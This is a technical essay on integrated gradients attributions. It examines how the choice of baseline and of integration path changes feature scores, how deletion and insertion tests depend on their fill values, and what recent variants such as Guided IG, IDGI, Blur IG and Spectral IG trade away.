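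*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that users start with a contrast, such as why this applicant scored higher than applicants without savings, and choose reference inputs that fit it. This makes the question explicit, but it can still have several answers. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), IG gives each feature 1/2, but removing either one lowers the output by 1, so a user who wants to know the effect of removing a single feature is asking a different question from the one IG answers.

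Some users want to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of predicting $Y$ from two features, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. The best model adds the two features, because that cancels $X_2$ and leaves $Y$. If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 3, then $X_1$ is −2, and IG with a baseline of zero gives scores of −2 and 3. The larger score goes to $X_2$, which carries no information about $Y$ by itself.

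If a disease affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age, a medical model may still use age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure as people get older. IG's score for age would correctly reflect that use, but a researcher who took the score as a sign that age is linked to the disease would be wrong. Gradients, LIME and SHAP have the same limitation, so it is no reason to prefer them to IG. Haufe and colleagues regard axioms such as sensitivity as useful sanity checks that do not establish whether an explanation is correct for a given purpose.

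In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should state what a user may conclude from an explanation. On their card for a rejected loan applicant, they advise having savings of 100 Deutschmarks. They add that any larger amount would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision. They built cards for SHAP and for counterfactual explanations, which suggest a change that would reverse a decision. A card for IG would at least have to name the baseline and warn against reading the scores as advice.

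Anyone who grades explanations has to decide which question an explanation answers before choosing the reference. If it describes how much each feature contributed to the change from a stated baseline, an accurate IG attribution from that baseline is a reasonable reference for people who accept the axioms behind it. If the explanation is that saving more would get the loan approved, the right reference is the model's decision with higher savings. With a score of $3x - 2x^2$, an explanation could match IG perfectly and still lead the applicant to save more when doing so lowers the score.

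## Whether any baseline is the right one

As the product of two inputs showed, integrated gradients can give different scores from different baselines even if nothing else changes. The same happens in a linear model. Take $F = 2a + b$ at the input $a = 0$, $b = 3$:

| Baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so each score is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The path and the number of steps don't affect the scores. Both rows satisfy completeness, because their scores sum to the change in $F$ from the baseline to the input, which is $3 - 0 = 3$ for the first baseline and $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$ for the second.

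With a baseline of (0, 0), $b$ gets all the credit. With a baseline of (1.5, 1.5), the low value of $a$ lowers the output more than the high value of $b$ raises it. An explanation that names $b$ as the feature with the largest effect is therefore right under the first baseline and wrong under the second. A researcher who can choose any baseline can give any score to a feature with a nonzero weight.

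### Features that match the baseline

In the first row, $a$ scores 0 although its weight is twice that of $b$, because its value equals its baseline value. For the same reason, black pixels in a photograph always score 0 against a black baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale in which IG does not highlight the whale's black parts. With a baseline of any other single colour, pixels of that colour score 0 instead.

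A baseline is meant to ensure that absent features get no credit. This causes problems when the value that stands for absence also has another meaning. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, IG with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar a score of 0, although such a reading would be fatal. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, a feature that stores categories as the numbers 0 to 3, where 0 is just the first category.

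The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are stored. Zero degrees is freezing in Celsius and far below freezing in Fahrenheit. For one experiment on handwritten digits in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) rescaled the pixels to run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, so an all-zero image was dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white.

Tan also repeats a test from earlier work that adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer so that its outputs stay the same. IG scores change with an all-zero baseline but not with a black one, because the value for black shifts with the data. Moving the zero baseline by the same constant restores the original scores. Likewise, under the affine scale invariance in the uniqueness theorems, scores stay the same after a change of units only if the analyst converts the baseline too.

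### The original criteria

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two criteria for a good baseline. The model's output at the baseline should be close to zero, so that users can read each attribution as a share of the output. The baseline should also contain no signal. They added the second criterion because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph meets the first criterion, but if it were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope.

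A black image meets both criteria for the object classifiers that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan studied, because it scores near zero and contains no objects. They noted that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text they used a zero vector, which isn't a valid input because no word has that vector. They argued that it still represents unimportance, because training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words toward zero.

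Whether a black image contains signal depends on the network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave image classifiers images made entirely of common filler, such as a single colour or noise, and found that the classifiers assigned most of them to some class with high confidence. This is compatible with the first criterion, because a network can give "fireboat" a score near zero while giving another class a high score.

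Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that the first criterion seemed workable only because IG's early uses were mostly on classifiers, whose final step pushes the probabilities of unlikely classes toward zero. They worked with DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects. DETR still outputs boxes when the image is completely black, and the coordinates of those boxes need not be near zero. Finding an image that produces near-zero coordinates would mean running the network backwards, which Cui and Fan consider almost impossible.

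Cui and Fan therefore drop the criterion and choose the baseline from the input alone. Any image will do, provided that the user reads the scores as explaining the difference between two outputs by the difference between two inputs, which is the reading that completeness supports. They still prefer all zeros, because they think that people and models both judge an image by its pixel values, starting from zero. Tan's rescaled digits are a counterexample, since zero there was neither black nor any other natural starting point.

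Another proposal is to judge explanations by *attribution error*, which is a different name for the completeness gap. It can't help with choosing a baseline, because with enough steps it is close to zero for every baseline.

### Other ways to represent absence

The main alternatives to black each assume something different about what it means for a feature to be missing. Suppose that a pixel on the killer whale has a brightness of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the network's score for "killer whale" falls by 1 for each unit of brightness. The pixel's IG score is then its baseline value minus 0.1:

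| Baseline | Value for this pixel | IG score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.1 |
| Blurred image, if the neighbours are equally dark | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dataset mean, if it is 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum distance | 1 | 0.9 |

The pixel's darkness is evidence for a killer whale, but against black it counts as slight evidence against one.

*Blurring* the image produces a baseline that lacks fine detail. Its main attraction is that a blurred photograph looks to people like one with information removed. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so most of the attribution goes to edges and texture. The inside of an evenly coloured object scores close to 0, much as pixels that match a single-colour baseline do.

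*Uniform noise* represents a missing pixel as one that could have any value. A single noise image matches some of the input's pixels by chance, and those pixels get scores near 0 even if they matter, so users average over many draws. A variant adds Gaussian noise to the input. If the noise is weak, most of the photograph is still visible in the baseline, and the scores describe the effect of small changes to the input rather than of missing pixels.

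The *maximum distance* baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own. Bright pixels become black and dark ones white, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. The result is a harsh negative of the photograph. It still contains the object's outline, so it doesn't represent missing information, as Sturmfels and colleagues and Tan both point out.

The *dataset mean* treats a missing feature as one with its usual value. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image, which looks nothing like a typical photograph. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about physical systems, whose average state may never occur. It tests IG with a mean baseline on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. All three variables got little importance near the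 centre of the system's range of states, which is to be expected because the input there is close to the baseline.

*Maximum entropy* defines absence from the model's point of view. Tan objects that people choose baselines such as black because they look empty to people, which fails for a classifier that tells black images from white ones. Tan instead searches for the input that leaves the model as undecided as possible between its classes:

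$$x' = \arg\max_x \left(-\sum_{k} p_k(x)\log p_k(x)\right)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The sum is largest when all classes are equally likely. The result does not depend on the input being explained, so one search per model is enough.

In support, Tan trained small networks on artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label, so the right attribution was known. Among baselines with the same value for every feature, the one whose IG scores came closest to the truth was close to the one with the highest entropy. For handwritten digits, the right attribution was unknown, so Tan used a combination of several attribution methods as a substitute. The digit result therefore depends on the kind of comparison that Neely and colleagues reject.

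A larger problem is that many inputs can leave a model equally undecided. If a two-class model decides by whether $2a + b - 3$ is positive, it is undecided at both (1.5, 0) and (0, 3). For the input (2, 2), IG on this expression gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1 and 2 from the first baseline, but 4 and −1 from the second. The definition gives no reason to prefer either baseline. People also make adversarial images, like the altered microscope, by searching for an image that produces a desired output, so a baseline found this way may contain signal that nobody can see.

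### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is convincing, one can use many and average the scores. Computing full IG for each would be slow: 100 baselines with 50 steps each take 5,000 gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a cheaper version called *Expected Gradients*:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

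To estimate this average, the software draws a baseline $x'$ from a collection $D$, usually the training data, and then picks a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. It repeats this with new draws and averages the results. With the same number of gradients, this estimate is less precise than ordinary IG.

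Black pixels can now get credit, because most photographs in the training data are not black in the same place. Some blindness remains, though. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives feature $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average in $D$. IG gives the same score when its baseline is the mean, so a feature with an average value scores 0. If $a$ and $b$ both average 1.5 in the training data, Expected Gradients gives the scores in the second row of the first table.

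The method of Erion and colleagues replaces a choice that IG requires with the choice of $D$, although they write that it eliminates the choice. A bank, for example, can compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, and the scores will differ. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether choosing a distribution merely postpones the problem.

Sometimes the purpose of an explanation determines the baseline. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, cites work in particle physics that got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a baseline of zeros. If a physicist wants to know what distinguishes an event from the background, the background is the baseline to compare it with.

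### Choosing a baseline by its test score

Researchers could also compare baselines with a deletion test, removing the features IG ranks highest under each baseline and choosing the baseline that makes the model's output or accuracy fall fastest. This is safer than judging heat maps by eye. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on digits with a patch in one corner that revealed the answer. A simple edge detector produced the more sensible-looking maps, even though the network was relying on the patch.

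Haug and colleagues ran such a test on five tabular datasets, including sensor readings, spam emails and criminal records. They tried six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including IG. For IG, they trained a network with one hidden layer, replaced a growing share of the top-ranked features with random noise, and recorded how far the F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of classification accuracy that also works when one class is rare.

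No baseline was always best. A constant, a blurred input, Gaussian noise and samples from the training data all did well on average, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did no better than a random ranking. On a card fraud dataset, all the baselines did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. They rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero. If their constant was zero, it was also the mean of those features, which may explain why such a crude baseline did well.

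Sturmfels and colleagues got a different result with 1,000 photographs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Uniform noise and the training data were among the best baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do better still if the test also replaced pixels with uniform noise.

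In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with a fill value $c_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, which is the feature's IG score from the baseline $c$. The output therefore falls fastest when the test removes features in the order given by IG with the fill value as its baseline. Choosing a baseline by this test means choosing the one that matches the fill, which the tester must already have chosen.

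The value used to replace removed features can also determine which method scores better. For $2a + b$ at (0, 3), replacing features with zeros favours IG from a zero baseline, because removing $b$ takes the output from 3 to 0 while removing $a$ changes nothing. If the test instead lowers each removed feature by 0.5, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $b$ lowers it by 0.5. This test favours plain gradients, which rank $a$ first.

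Picard and colleagues prove the first of these results for all linear models. They also claim that plain gradients are best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, but their proof of this has a sign error. Adding noise to the feature with the largest positive weight raises the model's output the most, so the gradient ranking does worst. The claim is correct if the test subtracts the noise. The best ranking still depends on the fill, so their general point holds.

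In deep networks, too, the ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test depends on the fill that replaces deleted pixels. On a ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the ranking of more than 15 methods changed markedly across 11 kinds of fill, among them zeros, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. That test covered 14,000 explanations. The ranking also changed markedly on a Vision Transformer, a more recent type of classifier, with 6,000 explanations and nine fills.

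Insertion tests work in the opposite direction, starting from an image made entirely of fill and restoring the top-ranked pixels first. On the ResNet50, the insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images. On the Vision Transformer, the insertion rankings depended more on the fill. Even with the deletion score subtracted from the insertion score, the ranking of 12 methods still varied over ten fills.

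Papers still compare methods by this difference, which they often call DiffID. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean baseline and 0.304 with a blurred baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs. Guided IG, a variant with a different path, scored 0.098 higher than IG with the zero baseline and 0.015 lower than IG with the blurred one. Whether IG or Guided IG looks better therefore depends on the baseline as well as the fill.

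Erion and colleagues report that Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, mostly by a few percent. The benchmarks replace removed features with their means, with resampled values or with estimates from the other features. These replacements come from the data, as do the baselines of Expected Gradients, so the tests may favour that method. The 18 benchmarks are also variations on one test, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would.

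A neutral fill would end the circularity, but Picard and colleagues found none. They wanted a fill to remove information while keeping the image close to the training data, but the existing fills that did better at one did worse at the other. Software that paints in a plausible replacement can fail to remove any information. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the software replaces the snow with more snow.

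Their solution is to search for an image that sets the activations in the network's last hidden layer to zero. This gave a better compromise, but the image differs greatly from one network to the next. Such a fill would also tend to favour attributions with a similar baseline, by the same reasoning as in the linear case. Tan's proposal to use the maximum entropy baseline as the fill in deletion tests has this problem by design.

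### A path through a flat region

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example in which IG scores are zero for every feature. They use it to motivate a method for language models that adds other information to gradients, such as the curvature of the output and the effect of masking words. The function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

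with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). On the line between them, $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ rises from −4 to −2 and never becomes positive. The output and its gradient are 0 all the way, so both features score 0. Yet both features can affect the output, which is 0.1 at (2.1, 0), for example.

The reply is that the output is the same at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. The function is also 0 everywhere in the square between the baseline and the input. This matters because a function can have equal outputs at both ends and still rise and fall between them, as $4x(1-x)$ does. Shapley-Shubik and every method that follows a monotone path would also give two zeros. To find out what a larger $x_1$ would do, a user can run IG from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2.1, 0), which gives $x_1$ a score of 0.1.

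Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that IG succeeds if the path crosses into the active region, but add that smooth networks have nearly flat regions where IG scores can be tiny. The same reply applies if the function is nearly flat along the whole path, since the output then hardly changes. The example is still a useful warning for reference explanations. If a grader picks a baseline at which the model behaves almost as it does at the input, the reference scores are close to zero and their ranking may consist mostly of numerical error. Comparing the model's outputs at the baseline and the input before computing any agreement score would catch the simplest cases.

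### A defect, or part of the question

Much of the work on baselines treats the need to choose one as a defect. *FRInGe* describes a line of research that tries to make the choice less arbitrary by averaging over baselines, building sets of them or weighting the candidates. On this view, a good enough method would not require the user to choose a baseline.

Others hold that users specify what they want to know by choosing a baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage for this reason. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* scored routes through a network that reads handwritten digits, using black, grey, white and average images as baselines.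 It concludes that the choice of baseline changes what a score measures. With a black baseline, a score measures what a route contributes as its input rises, while with a brighter one it may measure what happens as the input falls.

The second view fits the linear example better. Both rows of the table are correct answers to different questions, and averaging them would only answer a third. The attempts to avoid choosing a baseline have instead required choosing the collection $D$, the starting point of a search for maximum entropy, or the fill value in a test.

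Some baselines are still better than others. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's needs a baseline with normal blood sugar, so zero would be wrong. Research on better baselines is useful because someone with a clear question can still choose a baseline that represents it badly, such as an average state that never occurs. Experiments can also measure how much the baseline matters apart from the path, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* does.

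Treating the baseline as part of the question helps less when people have no particular comparison in mind. Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a fireboat may not be able to say what the photograph should be compared with. Likewise, a language model's explanation may name "tormented" as the word behind its verdict on a film without specifying whether the comparison is with a blank, a milder word or an average review. IG gives a different reference for each of these, so a grader who picks one adds a comparison that wasn't in the explanation. Graders could ask for explanations that state their comparison, or compute the agreement score for several reasonable baselines and report the range. If an explanation scores well with one baseline and badly with another, a single score would mostly reflect the grader's choice.

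## How far the choice of path changes the result

Once the analyst has chosen a baseline, the path determines how the features share the change in output. Take $F = x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 3:

| Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Raise $x_1$ to 1, then $x_2$ to 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Raise $x_2$ to 3, then $x_1$ to 1 | 3 | 0 |
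| Raise $x_2$ to 5, then $x_1$ to 1, then lower $x_2$ to 3 | 5 | −2 |

The slope for each feature is the current value of the other. If $x_1$ rises first, $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0. When $x_2$ then rises by 3, its slope is 1, so it gets the full 3. The last path overshoots, so one score exceeds the total and the other is negative.

### Why only interactions matter

All four rows add up to 3 because completeness holds on every path, and the total depends only on the path's two ends. A different path can only move credit from one feature to another. If each feature acts on its own, the path doesn't affect the scores. In $x_1 + x_2^2$, each slope depends only on the feature's own value, so the scores are 1 and 9 on every path.

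For a smooth function of two features, the amount that moves has a simple formula. Suppose that path $A$ runs above path $B$ in a plot with $x_1$ across and $x_2$ up, and let $R$ be the region between them. Then

$$\text{score}_1(A) - \text{score}_1(B) = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2$$

The mixed derivative measures how two features interact, meaning how much the slope for one changes as the other rises. For the product it is 1 everywhere, so the difference equals the area between the paths. The box between baseline and input has an area of 3, and the straight line cuts it in half, so the difference is 1.5.

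The path also determines whether a feature can get credit if its value is the same in the baseline and the input. On a monotone path, such a feature stays constant, so it scores 0. No monotone path can therefore give credit to the black parts of the killer whale when the baseline is black. A path on which features can change and then return to their original values can give them credit, but it may violate sensitivity (a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity (a) only for monotone paths. For example, $x_1(1 - x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and only $x_1$ differs between those points. If the path goes through (0, 1) and (1, 1), $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ gets all the credit.

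### Two complaints about the straight line

Critics say the straight-line path picks up noise after the model's output has levelled off and passes through inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the first effect on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each line where the output had completed 90% of its rise and computed IG separately for the steep part before the split and the flat part after it. With Inception-v3, an image classifier, the split came 28% of the way along on average. The scores from the flat part were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part, although they add up to a tenth of the rise, because large positive and negative scores can cancel, as 5 and −4.9 do. The full IG map was also more similar to the map from the flat part (a cosine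 similarity of 0.88) than to the one from the steep part (0.63).

This complicates the case for a method designed to avoid the flat region. In a deletion test, ranking pixels by their scores from the steep part of the path worked better than ranking them by full IG on all three networks tested, and ranking them by the flat part worked worse. But the test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, which were also the IG baseline. The result also doesn't show that the scores from the flat part are all noise. An output can stay level because some features push it up while others push it down, and IG is meant to credit both.

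*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* keeps the straight path but gives more weight to gradients near the input, where Miglani and colleagues found the problem. In its standard form, it multiplies the gradient at position $\alpha$ by $\alpha$. If the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of each score falls to a third of its usual value. But a constant gradient yields half its usual score, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. The scores also no longer add up to the full change in the model's output from the original baseline.

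The second complaint is about the intermediate images on the path. Those near the black end are almost black, and the network's gradients on them may have little to do with how it handles normal photographs. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) add in *Attribution in Scale and Space* that a path can create features by accident. When they used random noise as the baseline, IG highlighted spots outside a starfish, which they attribute to patterns that the noise introduced.

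### Letting the gradients choose the order

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), try to keep the path away from steep regions that have nothing to do with the prediction. Their method, Guided IG, starts at the baseline. At each step, it computes the gradient and looks at the pixels that have not reached their final values. It moves only the 10% of these with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign, toward the photograph, and repeats until the whole image matches. Pixels with steep slopes move later, ideally after their slopes have become smaller.

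This rule gives an extreme result when applied to the product with very small steps. Both slopes are 0 at the baseline, so both features start to move, $x_2$ three times as fast. From then on $x_2$ has the smaller slope, so it moves all the way to 3 first and receives almost no credit, while $x_1$ receives the full 3. At an input of (1, 1) the features stay equal and share the credit equally, but at (1, 1.01) $x_1$ again receives all of it. It is hard to grade explanations against a reference that can change this much after a tiny change in the input.

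Guided IG satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it preserves symmetry. This does not contradict the uniqueness of the straight line, because their path changes with the model. For the same reason, Guided IG does not satisfy linearity. If the model becomes $x_1x_2 + x_2$, the slope for $x_2$ starts at 1, so the path changes $x_1$ first, and $x_1$ scores 0 while $x_2$ scores 6, whereas linearity would require each to score 3.

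The user can keep the path close to the straight line by cutting the line into segments and running Guided IG on each. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well each method picked out the regions that people had marked. Using segments made a large difference on 165 photographs of retinas, where plain IG scored 0.833, Guided IG scored 0.619, and Guided IG made to meet the line at 20 points scored 0.863. A simple edge detector scored 0.643. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, Guided IG scored higher without segments (0.712) than with them (0.696), and plain IG scored 0.655. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

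### Dividing each step differently

IDGI leaves the path alone and changes how each step's credit is divided. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split every step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The second part does not change the output, so they treat any credit from it as noise. If the output changes by $d$ in a step and the gradient is $g$, feature $i$ gets

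$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d$$

On the straight line for the product, the slope for $x_1$ is always three times the slope for $x_2$. Its square is therefore nine times as large, so the scores are 2.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$ instead of 1.5 each.

The formula doesn't account for how far each feature moved, which is a problem even when features don't interact. For $x_1 + x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 0), IDGI gives each feature 0.5, although $x_2$ never changed. The same example breaks linearity, since explaining $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate models and adding the scores would give 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity but consider this unimportant, because people usually explain one complex network rather than a sum of several. They report large improvements on 11 image classifiers.

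IDGI satisfies completeness at every step by construction, so its scores add up exactly even with far too few steps. Users therefore can't use the total to check for numerical error.

### From coarse to fine

Blur IG, a method by Xu and colleagues, sharpens the photograph instead of fading it in. It starts from a heavily blurred copy and reduces the blur step by step, multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's change in that step. They chose Gaussian blur because increasing it never creates or strengthens a light or dark spot. The method also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. Most of the credit for a steel arch bridge came while the image was still quite blurred, whereas most of it for a Maltese dog came when the image was nearly sharp.

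For one container that the network called "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG from a noise baseline highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which is some independent evidence that the label mattered.

Blur IG satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but not symmetry. Two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can have different neighbours, so they change differently as the image sharpens. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry makes little sense for images because it ignores where pixels are. The blurred image is a baseline, and the user has to choose how blurred it is, although they say that the method needs no baseline.

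*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* introduced Spectral IG in May 2026. The method splits the difference between photograph and baseline into simple patterns using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. The largest patterns usually hold the broad shapes and the smallest hold texture and noise. The path adds the largest first. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the patterns overlap as they fade in, and at 1 the path is the straight line. At the usual setting of 0.4, the largest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half that size fades in between 30% and 70%, and the smallest fades in over roughly the last 40%.

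Spectral IG does not preserve all of IG's guarantees, although the 2026 paper says it does. A pixel that is black in both images can brighten along the path. In a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black, the largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of 0.45. Spectral IG can therefore credit unchanged pixels, and it no longer guarantees sensitivity (a). It also replaces symmetry with the property that, if flipping or rotating the image never changes the output, the scores flip or rotate with the image.

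With a ResNet18 classifier on ImageNet, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.159 for IG and 0.342 for Spectral IG. Blur IG, which also goes from coarse to fine but starts from a blurred baseline, reached 0.312. The paper states that the mathematical case for Spectral IG's ordering does not show that the attribution scores are faithful. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG came close to plain IG only when it was set to follow a nearly straight path.

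### Paths through generated images

Another answer to the second complaint is to use an image generator to create the images along the path. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. The method finds the smoothest path between the codes of the baseline and the input, decodes points along it, and adds up gradients over the resulting images. The classifier in the paper's experiments was trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so these images are closer to its training data than they would be to an ordinary classifier's.

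*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses a model that gradually turns random noise into photographs. Running the model backward from a photograph produces a noise image, which is the baseline, and the images in between form the path. The method aims for the flow that moves noise to photographs with the least total motion, so that the classifier doesn't affect the choice of path. The paper acknowledges that each photograph's path is a straight line in the ideal case. The method is then IG with a baseline matched to the photograph, and any curve in practice comes from an imperfect generator.

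Here is how the remedies compare with IG on the original axioms. All of them keep completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance.

| Method | What it changes | Guarantees it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Order in which pixels change | Linearity |
| IDGI | Division of each step | Linearity; sensitivity (a), unless the output only rises or only falls |
| Blur IG | Path and baseline | Symmetry, sensitivity (a) |
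| Spectral IG | Path | Symmetry, sensitivity (a) |
| Generated paths that ignore the classifier | Path and baseline | Symmetry, sensitivity (a) |

### Separating the baseline from the path

When a method changes the path and the baseline together, a better score does not show which change helped. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026), Emre Kavak and Christian Wachinger write any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

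$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0$$

The choice of $x'$ sets how much change there is to explain, and $\xi_t$ can only redistribute it, so the experiments could vary one at a time. They used three sets of photographs (ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers) and two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2. The curved paths came from two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and an older diffusion model. Each generator was tested in 48 comparisons using nine metrics, three of which need the object's outline and so could not be used on the flowers.

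The first experiment straightened the paths and kept each photograph's generated baseline. With the diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. The paper describes this as preserving or improving quality, which is fair for the diffusion model but slightly overstates the result for PixelDiT. The average differences for PixelDiT were small, however. For example, the deletion score went from 0.136 to 0.137.

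They then shuffled the generated baselines, so that each photograph got a baseline made for a different photograph. Deletion scores improved in all 12 combinations of generator, dataset and classifier, although they should have worsened if matched baselines were useful. Over all metrics and both generators, shuffling improved scores in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7.

Next they dropped the generator and drew each baseline at random from a Gaussian distribution, clipped to the range of valid pixel values. A straight line from one such noise image beat the diffusion paths in 40 comparisons and lost in none. Against PixelDiT it won 23 and lost 5. Finally, they averaged the scores over straight lines from 16 noise images, a variant of Expected Gradients that needs no training data. These are the averages over datasets and classifiers:

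| Metric | Plain IG, black baseline | PixelDiT path | One noise baseline | 16 noise baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
| Insertion | 0.277 | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.458 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.207 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.203 | 0.277 | 0.245 | 0.358 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.158 | 0.369 | 0.373 | 0.550 |
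| Top pixel on the object | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.851 |
| Top 1,000 pixels on the object | 0.683 | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.801 |
| Overlap with the whole object | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| Similarity to the map for a random class (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.527 | 0.400 |

The averaged version ranked first of 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The ranking excludes methods that ran only on ResNet-50. One of these, Guided Grad-CAM, put more of its top pixels on the object than the averaged version did on the same network, but its maps hardly changed when it explained a different class.

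The averaged version also uses 16 times as many gradients as plain IG. A single noise baseline is a fairer comparison because it takes about as much compute as plain IG and also follows a straight line. It beat plain IG on all nine averages, so changing the baseline was enough to improve them.

The path still matters somewhat. Kavak and Wachinger also averaged 16 paths from a single noise baseline, changing the pixels at different random rates on each path. This improved deletion about three quarters as much as averaging over 16 baselines did, and insertion almost two thirds as much, but it achieved hardly any of the improvement in faithfulness correlation. With the same amount of computation, averaging over baselines was better in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one. From the same black baseline, Guided IG also did better than plain IG on seven of the nine averages. It did about equally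 well on class similarity and scored lower on insertion.

The results weaken the second complaint about the straight line, that it passes through unfamiliar images. A photograph heavily mixed with noise is no more natural than a dim one, yet lines through such noisy images did better than lines from black, so unfamiliar images can hardly be the whole explanation for the black baseline's problems.

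### How much weight the results can bear

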